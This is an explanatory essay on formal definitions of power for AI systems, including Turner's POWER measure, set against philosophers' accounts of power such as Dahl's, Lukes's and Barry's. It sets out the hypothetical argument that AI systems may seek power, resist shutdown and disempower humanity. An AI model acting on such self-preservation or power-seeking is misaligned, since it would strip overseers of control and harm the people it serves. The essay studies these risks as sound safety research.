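# Formal Definitions of Power for AI Systems and the Ordinary Notion of Power

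## What a formal definition of power is for

In everyday speech, power is the ability to get things done, or to get other people to do them. One of the main worries among researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence is that AI systems will acquire too much power, and several of their proposed remedies would have AI systems protect human power. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have also tried to define power as a number that anyone could calculate from a description of an agent and its surroundings. An *agent* is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, or a program that plans. One definition averages how well the agent could do across many possible goals. Another measures how much information the agent's actions can carry into what happens next. A more recent one compares what happens when the agent acts on its own values with what would have happened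 if it had acted on different ones. Which definition is best depends partly on what it is for.

### The argument from power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known argument that AI systems seeking power could cause an existential catastrophe. It argues that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion. People will have strong incentives to build them. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Some deployed systems will then seek power over people, to the point of permanently disempowering more or less everyone, and this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction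 of humanity's long-term potential. The middle of the argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that certain things, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help an agent achieve whatever it finally wants, so a capable planner will tend to pursue them. Carlsmith put the probability that every step holds at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

In a footnote, Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever tends to be useful to many different agents with many different aims, given their surroundings. For a more formal definition, he refers readers to a 2020 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Bales adopts Carlsmith's rough definition in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* and uses it to explain why AI systems might seek power at all. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the concept has little explicit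 role in the papers by Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) that launched the idea of instrumental convergence. Those papers listed particular things an AI would want, and later writers grouped them under the heading of power.

If power is whatever helps with most goals, then it is useful "almost by definition", as Carlsmith says, but this doesn't establish that it is also what people fear losing. Carlsmith does insist that whether an AI will actually seek power because it is useful is an empirical question. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid might plan cleverly to send all the current to one town and never consider a plan that involves grabbing more control. But even if AIs do seek power in this sense, the definition doesn't establish that their having it would endanger anyone.

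Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, find three meanings of "power" in this argument. Resource control is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. Goal-robust power is a position from which an agent can reach one particular goal whatever happens along the way. An agent has goal-agnostic power to the extent that an observer who does not know its goal would expect it to get what it wants. The President of the United States controls enormous resources but has only moderate goal-agnostic power, because the office is a hindrance to somebody who wants to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. Most people would take an easy $10 million, but many would go out of their way not to become president. Levinstein and Rushing conclude that an AI with goals will seek robustness, that humanity should mostly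 fear losing control of resources, and that whether seeking robustness leads to that loss depends on what the AI wants.

### Prediction, measurement and objective

A definition of power can do at least three jobs, and they pull in different directions.

One is prediction. Here the aim is to say what an agent will go after when nobody knows its final goals. Tarsney does this by asking what an agent with randomly generated goals would probably choose. The test of such a definition is whether agents really do move to where the number is higher, and it can pass that test without matching ordinary usage at all. (In 2025 Tarsney judged that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim that agents tend to seek power.)

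Someone who wants to measure an AI system's power today, or tell whether it has grown since last year, needs a number that rises with the system's control over things people depend on. What the system is likely to do with that control is a separate question. Levinstein and Rushing note that a man who could become king of the world but declines is still powerful, though less so than an actual king.

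The most demanding use of a formal definition of power is as an AI's objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a system that steers towards a high long-run aggregate of human power, with extra weight on the people who have least. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI model whose overriding objective is to empower its *principals*, the people it should serve, to guide, correct and control it. Errors in the definition matter more here than in measurement, because a capable optimiser will search for any way to raise the number, including ways nobody had in mind.

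An objective also has to produce good conduct, and its designers may accept some loss of accuracy to get it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have the AI assume that a person plans for the least helpful thing the AI might still do. They say they chose this assumption for its incentives rather than its realism. The AI can then raise the person's score by ruling out unhelpful actions in advance, for instance by labelling its buttons properly. Their formula also squares a person's chance of reaching each possible goal before adding the chances up. Somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2. Somebody who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can get an even chance at any of the four and scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1. Without the squaring, both would score 2, and the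 AI would gain nothing by making the person's prospects more reliable.

An example in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows how a definition can do one of these jobs and fail at another. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the power-seeking argument, starts with an agent that can enter one of two ordinary rooms or shut down for good. Thorstad then replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of situations that the agent can never leave and where nothing happens except harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. To simplify the case and put numbers on it, suppose that there is only one room, with three resting places, that Dreamland has sixteen, and that the agent's liking for each place is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). When the alternative to the room is shutdown, which is a single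 place, the agent can expect 0.75 from the room and 0.5 from shutdown, and its favourite place is in the room three times out of four. When the alternative is Dreamland, the agent can expect about 0.94 there, and its favourite place is in Dreamland sixteen times out of nineteen.

If power is how well an agent could do on average across possible goals, an agent has the most power in Dreamland, and we can use this definition to predict correctly that most such agents go there. But the definition doesn't measure anything worth worrying about, because an agent that counts sheep controls no money, factories or people. An AI told to maximise this number for its users would have reason to lock them in Dreamland.

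Even the prediction holds only if the agent values each way of counting sheep separately. Thorstad has some sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would regard them all as much the same. If the sixteen places share one random number, Dreamland is worth 0.5 on average and one agent in four chooses it, just as with plain shutdown. But this reply weakens the argument that AI systems will resist shutdown because shutdown is one state among many, since that argument depends on counting states.

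### The working vocabulary

Levinstein and Rushing describe two people taking a bus to an airport, one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. This example is enough to introduce the technical terms.

A *state* is the model's complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "at home with taxi money", "beside a broken-down bus" or "at the airport". An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as hailing a taxi. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "take the bus, and if it breaks down, take a taxi". A *reward function* assigns each state a number, which the agent receives when it is there, for example 1 for the airport and 0 for everywhere else. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 =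 0.81 now.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these with the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the bus reaches the airport with probability 0.8 and strands its passengers with probability 0.2, those probabilities are the same however many buses the traveller missed last week.

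A *utility function* scores whole outcomes, such as 1 for catching the flight and 0 for missing it, instead of giving rewards along the way. A utility function that guides what an agent does is also called the agent's *values*. Tarsney prefers utility functions because a discounted sum of rewards is a rather special kind of goal, and a claim about nearly all goals should not depend on it. The *expected value* of a policy is its average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a taxi from the roadside makes the flight nine times in ten. The traveller with taxi money then has an expected value of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and the one without has 0.8. The gap of 0.18 is a crude measure of how much the money adds to that traveller's power to catch a plane.

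A *causal graph* represents the trip as boxes with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow runs from what the traveller wants to what she does, and arrows run from what she does and from the condition of the bus to where she ends up. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if one box had been different and everything that does not depend on it had stayed the same. An example is "If she had wanted to stay at home, she would not be at the airport." If this is true, what she wants makes a difference to where she is. It would be false if her friends would have driven her to the airport anyway.

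### The choices every definition makes

An agent is able to do more than she actually does, so a definition of power has to vary something about her. It can vary her goal and check whether she could also have reached the beach or the hospital if she had wanted to. It can instead vary her action, as in the channel-capacity empowerment that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, which measures how many distinguishable results her possible actions can produce. Heitzig and Potham object that this quantity has no clear connection with attaining goals. A definition can also vary her values, but only as the source of her action. It then measures how much worse the outcome would have been, judged by her actual values, if she had acted like someone who wanted something else.

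Varying the goals also raises the question of which goals to include. In a 2020 talk, posted online under the name TurnTrout, Turner proposed understanding power as the ability to achieve goals in general. A listener, habryka, objected that averaging over goals requires weights, and that if all the weight goes to strange goals that favour being unable to do anything, the power-seeking disappears. Turner replied that in a model with finitely many states one can treat the states even-handedly, but had no comparable method for utility functions in general, of which there are infinitely many.

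The choice of baseline also matters, because a raw score such as 0.98 includes things the agent had no part in. The version of Turner's measure that Thorstad presents subtracts the reward of the agent's current state, because power concerns what the agent can still affect. Other definitions compare the agent's action with doing nothing, or with acting on different values. With an afternoon on the sofa as the baseline, the whole 0.98 is due to the traveller with taxi money. If her friends would otherwise have fetched her and made the flight with probability 0.95, her own efforts add only 0.03.

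What the agent knows matters just as much. TurnTrout imagines someone whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Because human brains are not secure systems, there may be some bizarre sequence of twitches that would incapacitate every soldier who saw it. The best possible policy would start with those twitches, so a definition that assumes this policy counts the victim as quite powerful. The proposed fix is to ask how well a person with human abilities and limited information would really do at each goal. This matches the ordinary judgment that the victim has little power, but it requires specifying which plans a person could find, and the talk ended without a clean way to do that. Heitzig and Potham include habit and error in the definition itself by modeling people as acting partly by default and partly by imperfect calculation.

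Finally, an agent's power depends on how other agents respond. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize a ramp and lock it away. They had no direct use for the ramp, but it was worth controlling because the seekers had learned to use it to get into the hiders' room. A definition that treats the seekers as a fixed part of the environment would miss this. One can hold other agents' behaviour constant, predict it from social norms, or assume the worst, and each choice gives the same person a different amount of power. The taxi money was worth 0.18 assuming the driver keeps to the meter, but it is worth nothing if the driver sees that the passenger is desperate and asks for more than she has.

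## The tests: what people and philosophers mean by power

Judging whether a formula captures power in the ordinary sense requires cases where most people already know whether someone has power. Political scientists and philosophers have been collecting such cases since the 1950s, often to refute each other. They agree about many of the examples even though they still disagree about what power is.

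### Changing what others do

In *The Concept of Power*, Robert Dahl (1957) imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. Every driver does, but anyone who claimed to have made them do it would seem mentally ill. Dahl then imagines a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight on. The policeman orders the cars to turn, and they do. He clearly has power over the drivers, while the man on the corner has none. Dahl explains the difference by saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

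To measure the amount, Dahl subtracts one probability from another:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

Here w is something A might do, x is B's response, and the upright bar means "given that". M stands for *Macht*, German for power. The man on the corner scores zero, because drivers keep to the right just as reliably without him. Dahl also considers one of his students, Jones, who has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him politely to read it, the chance stays the same, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. The teacher's power, as measured by M, therefore depends on which of his possible acts one puts into the formula.

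M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would otherwise stay home on Saturday morning but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Dahl admits that people don't ordinarily think of this as power, and M includes it only because the calculation leaves out the father's intentions. If the father noticed the pattern, he would have power of the ordinary kind, since he could get the boy out of the house by asking him to stay.

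The subtraction gives the wrong answer when someone else would have done the same thing. If a second officer would have waved the cars the same way, the first officer's M is zero, even though he is directing all the traffic. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, recognises this problem and suggests requiring only that the outcome would not otherwise have come about in exactly the same way, where "the way" includes the agent's use of power. This lets us count the first officer as having power, but only if we can already tell a use of power from mere involvement. The man on the corner could equally say that, without him, the traffic would not have kept right under his command.

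Dahl considered only relations between people, so M measures *power-over*, the ability to affect what another agent does or gets. *Power-to* is the ability to bring things about, whether or not anyone else is involved. Braham (2004) argues in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* that power-over implies power-to but not the reverse. Having power over someone requires being able to do something that affects them, but a person who can throw a rock twenty metres may have no power over anybody.

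Theorists disagree about which effects on other people count. The political scientist Keith Dowding defines social power as the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. The philosopher Rainer Forst says power works by changing the reasons people act on, so power has probably broken down when a dictator actually shoots a dissident. Gilabert replies that a threat to shoot works only if the victim believes the dictator can carry it out, and that dictators sometimes buy rifles simply to kill people. Ordinary usage supports Gilabert. It is less clear whether power over people has to be bad for them. Some theorists use "power over" only for harmful effects, while *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* treats it as something its subjects may welcome. Most people would say that parents have power over small children, and would not mean it as a criticism.

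### Having power and using it

In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Dahl measured power by recording who got their way in disputes over urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Researchers who used this method found that different groups won on different issues and concluded that no single elite was in charge. Lukes points out in *Power* (2005) that the method in effect equates power with its exercise. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whom Dahl was criticizing, had written that holding a position from which one can make important decisions matters more than whether one makes them.

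The philosopher Peter Morriss called this confusion the exercise fallacy in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). Power is a capacity, and a capacity can exist without ever being exercised, as a grain of salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. Braham's political example is the US Congress, which can override a presidential veto with a two-thirds majority and still has that power under a president who never vetoes anything. Anyone who measured power by counting decisions would miss this power, and would also miss the power of a general so feared that nobody will fight him.

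Morriss used the term "vehicle fallacy" for the opposite mistake, identifying power with the resources that supply it. Money for a taxi is no use on a road without taxis. Dahl made much the same point when he called the base of a person's power (patronage, charm, a right of veto) inert until somebody exploits it. Dowding replies that measuring power by resources is not a fallacy if one measures them relative to what other people have. Suppose two stranded travellers are bidding for the last taxi. A traveller with fifty dollars can outbid one who has forty but not one who has sixty. The reply seems right, but it requires specifying the taxi, the other traveller and the bidding as well as counting the money.

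Morriss also distinguished ability from what he called ableness. A concert pianist in a lifeboat has the ability to play Chopin but is not able to play it now. Both are ordinary meanings of "can". Most formal measures are calculated for a particular situation, so they come closer to measuring ableness, and a low score is not evidence that the agent lacks skill.

### What would happen if she wanted it

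Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, complained that political thought had no comprehensive framework for stating questions about power precisely, such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country. On Goldman's analysis, a person has power over an issue if it would turn out whichever way she wanted. This must hold for both outcomes. If it is going to rain tomorrow regardless, it would rain if she wanted rain, but it would not stay dry if she wanted it dry, so she has no power over the weather.

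This analysis allows for unused power, because it doesn't depend on what a person actually wants or does. It also implies that people can lack power because they don't know the means. Suppose a woman stands in front of a safe without knowing the combination. She can make the turns that would open it, but if she wanted it open, it would stay shut, so she has no power over whether it opens. If power required only that some sequence of movements would bring about the result, she would have it, and so would TurnTrout's victim in front of the soldiers.

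Ordinary speech allows both answers, and philosophers sometimes distinguish an epistemic sense of ability, which requires knowledge, from one that does not. "She could have opened it all along" is a natural thing to say once she has learned the combination. Before she learns it, though, a thief who wanted the jewels would have no reason to threaten her. For most purposes, then, people require that she know the combination or be able to find it easily. If it is on a slip of paper in the desk drawer, and she would look there within a minute of wanting the safe open, she has power over the safe. Knowledge also comes in degrees. If there are a thousand possible combinations and she has time to try fifty, she has a 5% chance of opening the safe, and it seems reasonable to say she has a little power over it.

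In 1968, Keith Lehrer gave the standard counterexample to these "would if she wanted to" analyses. Someone offers a person a bowl of sweets, some of them red. The red ones remind him of drops of blood, which horrifies him so much that he cannot bring himself to want one. If he did want one, he would take it, because nothing is wrong with his arm and nobody would stop him. On this analysis, then, he is able to take a red sweet. But most people would say that he is unable to, because he can't want one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities as one kind of power, and the counterexample is equally a problem for analyses of power in terms of what would happen if a person wanted something.

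Braham tries to limit this problem in a chapter written with Manfred Holler, which distinguishes being disinclined to do something from being unable to do it. In their example, Robinson Crusoe has a laptop on his island with *Treasure Island* and a Wagner opera on it. He hates Wagner and always reads the book, but he is still able to watch the opera. If he had a real phobia of Wagner, Braham and Holler would remove watching the opera from the list of things he can do before calculating his power. A Robinson who merely dislikes Wagner therefore has more power than one with a phobia.

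This is sensible, but somebody now has to decide which aversions are phobias, and the definition itself gives no help. A woman who says she could never betray her friend to the police probably means it, and if she changed her mind the friend would go to prison. Most people would say that she has power over the friend, and that the friend is lucky in her. They would treat her loyalty as a disinclination and the horror of red sweets as an inability, although both may be equally reliable guides to behaviour. The difference may be that she endorses her loyalty, while he would be glad to lose his horror. (Braham and Holler use the distinction between disinclination and inability mainly to attack voting-power indices that take the voters' own preferences into account.)

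### Getting what one wants by luck

A person can be successful, in the sense of always getting what he wants, and still have no power. Braham's example is a slave whose preferences always match his master's.

In a 1980 article, the political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out the definitions he used to separate the two. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. Power is how much opposition you could overcome, measured by how many unfavourable arrangements of other people's preferences you could be decisive in. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

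To see how these differ, suppose a property developer wants a council to approve a building and has good contacts she can ask to lobby for it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| The council is | Chance without lobbying (luck) | Chance with lobbying | Difference (decisiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| neutral | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| hostile | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

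A rival developer has no contacts, so lobbying doesn't change his chances. If the council is friendly this year, the well-connected developer has a 0.95 chance of success and her rival has a 0.90 chance. Judged by that year alone, her contacts are worth 0.05. People call her powerful even when the council is friendly because she could win over a hostile council and he could not.

Dowding took up Barry's idea and defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all the situations that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer. If the three kinds of council are equally likely, the well-connected developer has a power of 0.88. However, her rival scores 0.5, although nothing he does has any effect. The definition rightly varies other people's preferences, but it also counts luck as power. Averaging the difference that acting makes to each developer's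 chance of success gives 0.38 for her and zero for him, which is closer to the ordinary judgment.

Dowding also believes that luck can be systematic. Capitalists in a capitalist democracy tend to get what they want without having to act, because politicians who want to win elections need the economy to do well. Dowding calls them systematically lucky. They may also be powerful, which we can test by seeing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

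Lukes and Haglund think that much of this luck is really power. Capitalists constrain politicians through their ordinary business, without lobbying or making threats. A single lottery win may be luck, but when outcomes match the same group's interests year after year, somebody should ask what keeps the arrangement going. They point out that Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare quite differently from other capitalist countries, so how much power capitalists have is partly a political choice. In their view, calling that power luck treats it as if it were not a political matter.

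Part of this disagreement depends on whether policy would have been different if business owners had wanted something different, which neither side's terms capture very well. If politicians favour business for their own reasons, and would have done the same whatever the owners wanted, the owners are lucky in Barry's sense. If politicians find out what the owners want and supply it, the outcome depends on what the owners want, even though the owners do nothing.

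This second kind of case is also hard to judge. A baby's parents constantly work out what it wants and provide it, but people say only as a joke that the baby rules the household. A billionaire's staff do the same, and people seriously call the billionaire powerful. The difference seems to be what would happen if the service stopped. The billionaire could sack the staff and hire others, and the staff know this, whereas the baby could only cry. So when other people satisfy someone's wishes before she has done anything, whether we call her powerful ordinarily depends on what she could do if they didn't.

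### Wants that somebody else has shaped

Lukes distinguishes three ways of looking at power. The first, used in Dahl's New Haven study, looks at who prevails in open disputes. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added a second: people also have power if they can keep awkward issues from being discussed, for example by influencing a community's values and procedures so that only safe questions come up. Under criticism, they conceded that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or hidden, has to assume that people really do agree. Lukes disagreed, and his third view is that someone can also exercise power over another person by shaping what that person wants, so that no conflict arises. He considers power most effective when it is least observable.

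Most people would accept this in extreme cases. If a cult leader makes his followers want to hand over their savings, their doing so gladly is no evidence that he lacks power over them. Less extreme cases are harder to identify. Lukes quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly, who asked why people put up with domination if it hurts them. Tilly answered that they might be resisting in secret, get enough in return to make it worthwhile, be in no position to rebel, or not see where their true interests lie. Lukes agrees with Tilly that all of these are true to some extent. If so, quiet compliance alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone has shaped people's wants. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Lukes also discusses, doubts that delusions can persist on a mass scale and thinks that workers consent to capitalism because they actually gain something from it.

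Lukes and Haglund take an American example from Thomas Frank's book about Kansas. Campaigners often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a way to help small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed each year and the very rich benefited most. The example is persuasive, but it is a case of false belief. One could show the farmers the figures and see whether they still wanted the repeal. If they did, the case would be harder to judge.

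Definitions of power based on whether people get what they want run into trouble when someone else can shape those wants. Suppose a tenant wants a garden, and her landlord, who has none to offer, secretly gives her a drug that makes her content with a balcony. She now gets what she wants more often, and in Barry's terms she has become luckier, but nobody would say she has become more powerful. The landlord has shown considerable power over her. Goldman's analysis correctly implies that the drug leaves the tenant's power unchanged, because it depends on what would happen under each of the things she might want, and the drug changes none of those outcomes. For the same reason, the analysis doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

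People disagree more about what to call power when the means are more respectable. Gilabert counts rational persuasion as a way of exercising power, along with force and manipulation. On this view, a teacher who gives a pupil a lasting love of chemistry has exercised power over him. Many people would rather call this influence, and would say the pupil has gained power, since he now understands and can do more. They would probably change their minds if they learned that the teacher had hidden every other subject from him.

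### Doing things by another's leave

The philosopher Philip Pettit writes mainly about freedom, but one of his examples also matters for power. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do nearly everything she likes, but the law and customs of the time allow him to stop her whenever he chooses. Pettit argues in *Just Freedom* (2014) that Nora is not free, even in the things Torvald allows, because she does them only with his permission. He made the same argument in *Republicanism* (1997) about the slave of a kindly master. Nobody is interfering with the slave, but the master could at any moment, so the slave has reason to flatter him and keep him in a good mood.

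On Goldman's analysis, Nora has power over many issues. She would go out if she wanted to go out, and stay in if she wanted to stay in. This seems wrong because the analysis holds Torvald's affection fixed. Dowding's definition does better because it varies what other people prefer. In many of the situations where Torvald's preferences are different, Nora doesn't get her way.

But we cannot require power to survive every change in other people's preferences, because nearly everyone's power depends on somebody's cooperation. A president has the power to start a war even though generals must follow the orders, and a woman with money has the power to buy bread even though somebody must sell it to her. The number of people one depends on matters, and so does whether they can refuse without consequences. Suppose that each shopkeeper is willing to serve a customer nine days out of ten. A customer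 with one shop in reach gets bread with probability 0.9. A customer with three shops in reach, whose owners decide independently, gets it with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. The second customer still relies on other people, but does not have to please any particular one of them. Consequences matter because a general who refuses an order risks a court martial, whereas Torvald can refuse without any such risk.

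Ordinary usage is divided about how much power Nora has. She can get a lot done, and a tradesman who wanted something from the household might be wise to approach her first. But few people would say she has as much power over her own life as a woman who could do the same things without needing Torvald's permission.

### One concept or several

Dahl suspected that power is many things, because people in so many cultures have given it so many labels. He expected researchers to produce a variety of limited theories, each with its own definition, and no single theory of power. Even under his own definition, amounts of power were awkward to compare. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought the question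 of who had more power had no answer, because the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability can't be validly combined into one scale. Anyone who wants a single number has to choose how to weight them, and the choice will reflect what they care about.

Lukes goes further, holding that power is an *essentially contested* concept, meaning that people will always dispute its proper use because their values enter into it. In a passage reproduced on the review site Wordtrade, he says that the search for one generally satisfying definition is probably a mistake, since people are interested in power for such different reasons. Lukes and Haglund apply this to Dowding. They argue that classifying the advantages of capitalists as luck closes off the question of who is responsible for them, though it may look like neutral analysis.

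Dowding is a pluralist about power. He thinks that many definitions don't compete, because each is useful in its own setting, and that when two do compete, the better one belongs to the theory that explains more. He also thinks definitions should be as free of moral judgment as possible, because this makes it easier to see what people disagree about morally.

Gilabert distinguishes between definitions that report how a group of people use a word, definitions that stipulate a technical meaning, and definitions that propose how people should think. A proposal keeps what is valuable in existing usage and may change the rest. A formula meant only for prediction can be a pure stipulation. But a formula given to an AI as its objective, under the description "human power", is a proposal in this sense, and the people it affects can reasonably object if it leaves out what they mean by power.

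In practice, the disagreement is narrower than Lukes's phrase suggests. Lukes and Dowding disagree about capitalists, but both would say that the man on Dahl's street corner has no power over the traffic. A definition can therefore be wrong about clear cases like this one, even if nobody can settle the disputed ones.

### Seven tests

The following cases all involve a sluice gate that controls whether water reaches the fields in a valley, and Mara, who lives beside the gate. She wants the gate open unless the table says otherwise.

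| Test | Case | What ordinary usage says |
|---|---|---|
| Unused power | Mara can open or shut the gate, and leaves it alone all year. | She has power over the gate. |
| Luck | The gate has rusted open and nobody can move it. | She has no power over it, although she has what she wants. |
| Unknown means | A lever hidden in Mara's cellar works the gate, and she would not find it if she looked. | For most purposes she has no power over the gate. Some would say that she has it without knowing. |
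| Satisfaction without acting | A neighbour guesses what Mara wants each morning and sets the gate accordingly, while she does nothing. | Divided. She has little power if he is just being kind, and a lot if he is afraid of what she could do to him. |
| Altered wants | The gate has rusted shut, and a neighbour drugs Mara's tea so that she comes to want it shut. | She has gained no power, and the neighbour has power over her. Usage is divided if he changes her mind by honest argument. |
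| Dependence on goodwill | The owner of the gate moves it whenever Mara asks, and could stop doing so tomorrow. | The owner has the power over the gate. Usage is divided about how much Mara has. |
| Power over others | Mara can cut off the water that a farmer downstream needs. | She has power over the farmer, even if she is fond of him and would never do it. |

A definition can easily pass one of these tests in a way that makes another harder to pass. For example, a definition that counts only what Mara's own actions bring about gives the right answer when the neighbour sets the gate out of kindness. It gives the wrong answer when he does it out of fear, unless it also counts what she could do to him if he stopped. Letting the owner's wishes vary gives the right answer about goodwill. But if the farmer's wishes vary just as freely, the definition will include cases where he doesn't care about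 his crops, and so will understate Mara's power over him.

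## Averaging over goals: Turner's POWER

On Goldman's analysis, a person has power over an issue if it would turn out whichever way she wanted. This gives a yes or no answer for one issue at a time. Alexander Turner's measure, POWER, applies a similar idea to everything in a model at once and gives a number. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the average of how well an agent could do from its present state under each of many possible reward functions. Carlsmith refers readers to this paper for a formal definition. Turner and his co-authors have revised it heavily since the first version.

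They present POWER as a formal version of the "dispositional" view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They cite Faridun Sattarov's 2019 book *Power and Technology* for this view. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Turner added that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power".

### Building the formula

The paper's running example is a small map. An agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, which is permanent. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, each with a lower and an upper corner. In the right room, the agent can stay in either corner indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower corner, but if it moves to the upper one, it has to return at the next step.

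Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has a single goal, given by a reward function that pays 0.4 for each step in the lower right corner and 0.8 for each step in the upper right corner. An agent in the lower right corner collects 0.4 now. Its best policy is then to move up and stay there, which earns 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The total, 7.6, is the *optimal value*, written V*, of the lower right corner for this reward function.

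To measure ability across a range of goals, Turner and colleagues replace the single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions, called D. In the simplest case, D gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The average reward in the lower right corner is then 0.5 for the current step. The average reward in the better of the two corners is 2/3 for each later step, so the average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. For an agent that has shut down, the average is 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.

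This average has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about. It also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. At γ = 0.99 the average optimal value of shutdown is 50, and at γ = 0.999 it is 500, although an agent that has shut down controls nothing in either case. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the reward of the starting state, R(s), and multiply the result by (1 − γ)/γ:

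POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the starting state, and E means the average over reward functions R drawn from D. The multiplier works because the discounted weights of all the later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 in the example. Dividing by that total turns a sum of rewards into an average reward per step, so POWER stays on the same scale as the rewards. These are the results for γ = 0.9:

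| Where the agent is | Average optimal value | Minus the starting reward | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower corner | 5.79 | 5.29 | 0.59 |
| Right room, either corner | 6.50 | 6.00 | 0.67 |

The scores for shutdown and the right room are the same at every discount rate. The score for the left room depends on γ. A very impatient agent there scores almost 2/3, because it cares only about the next step and can spend that step in either corner. (Channel-capacity empowerment, by contrast, requires somebody to choose how many steps ahead to look.)

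More generally, an agent that can move at once to any of *n* states and stay there has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1). Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average reward of the best state in the whole model. An agent reaches that maximum if it can get to every state in one step and stay there.

With uniform rewards, the scale is very compressed at the top. Going from one lasting state to two adds 0.167, while going from a thousand to a million adds less than 0.001. This doesn't affect which of two positions has more POWER, but it makes it hard to measure how much more power a government has than a medium-sized company, since both might score above 0.99.

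### What the score includes

Suppose the only thing that matters in Mara's valley is whether the gate is open or shut. If she can set it either way, her POWER is 2/3. If the gate has rusted in place, her POWER is 1/2. Her POWER doesn't depend on what she does, so she keeps it even if she leaves the gate alone all year. It also stays the same if a neighbour drugs her into liking the gate as it is, because the formula averages over goals she might have. Both results match the ordinary notion of power.

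The 1/2 is harder to defend, because Mara can affect nothing with the gate rusted in place, yet she scores three-quarters as much as she would with full control. The formula subtracts the starting state's reward only for the first step, so a state she can't leave still gives her reward at every later step. This remaining score is luck in Barry's sense. One could remove it by also subtracting what Mara would get from a policy fixed before anybody knew her goal. The rusted gate would then score 0 and the working gate 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. With independent uniform rewards, this subtracts the same 1/2 from every state and doesn't change the ranking, so Turner and colleagues can leave the luck in when they only compare positions.

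A neighbour who guesses Mara's wishes each morning and sets the gate to suit her raises a different difficulty. In a Markov decision process, the reward function does not affect what happens next, so the model cannot represent somebody who responds directly to what Mara wants. A modeller could have him respond to something she does, such as a gesture, but then she would no longer be getting what she wants without acting.

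### Which goals to average over

The formula works for any bounded distribution of rewards, and a state's POWER can change completely with the distribution. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. If all the weight is on wanting the gate open, Mara has a POWER of 1 when the gate has rusted open, the same as if she could move it.

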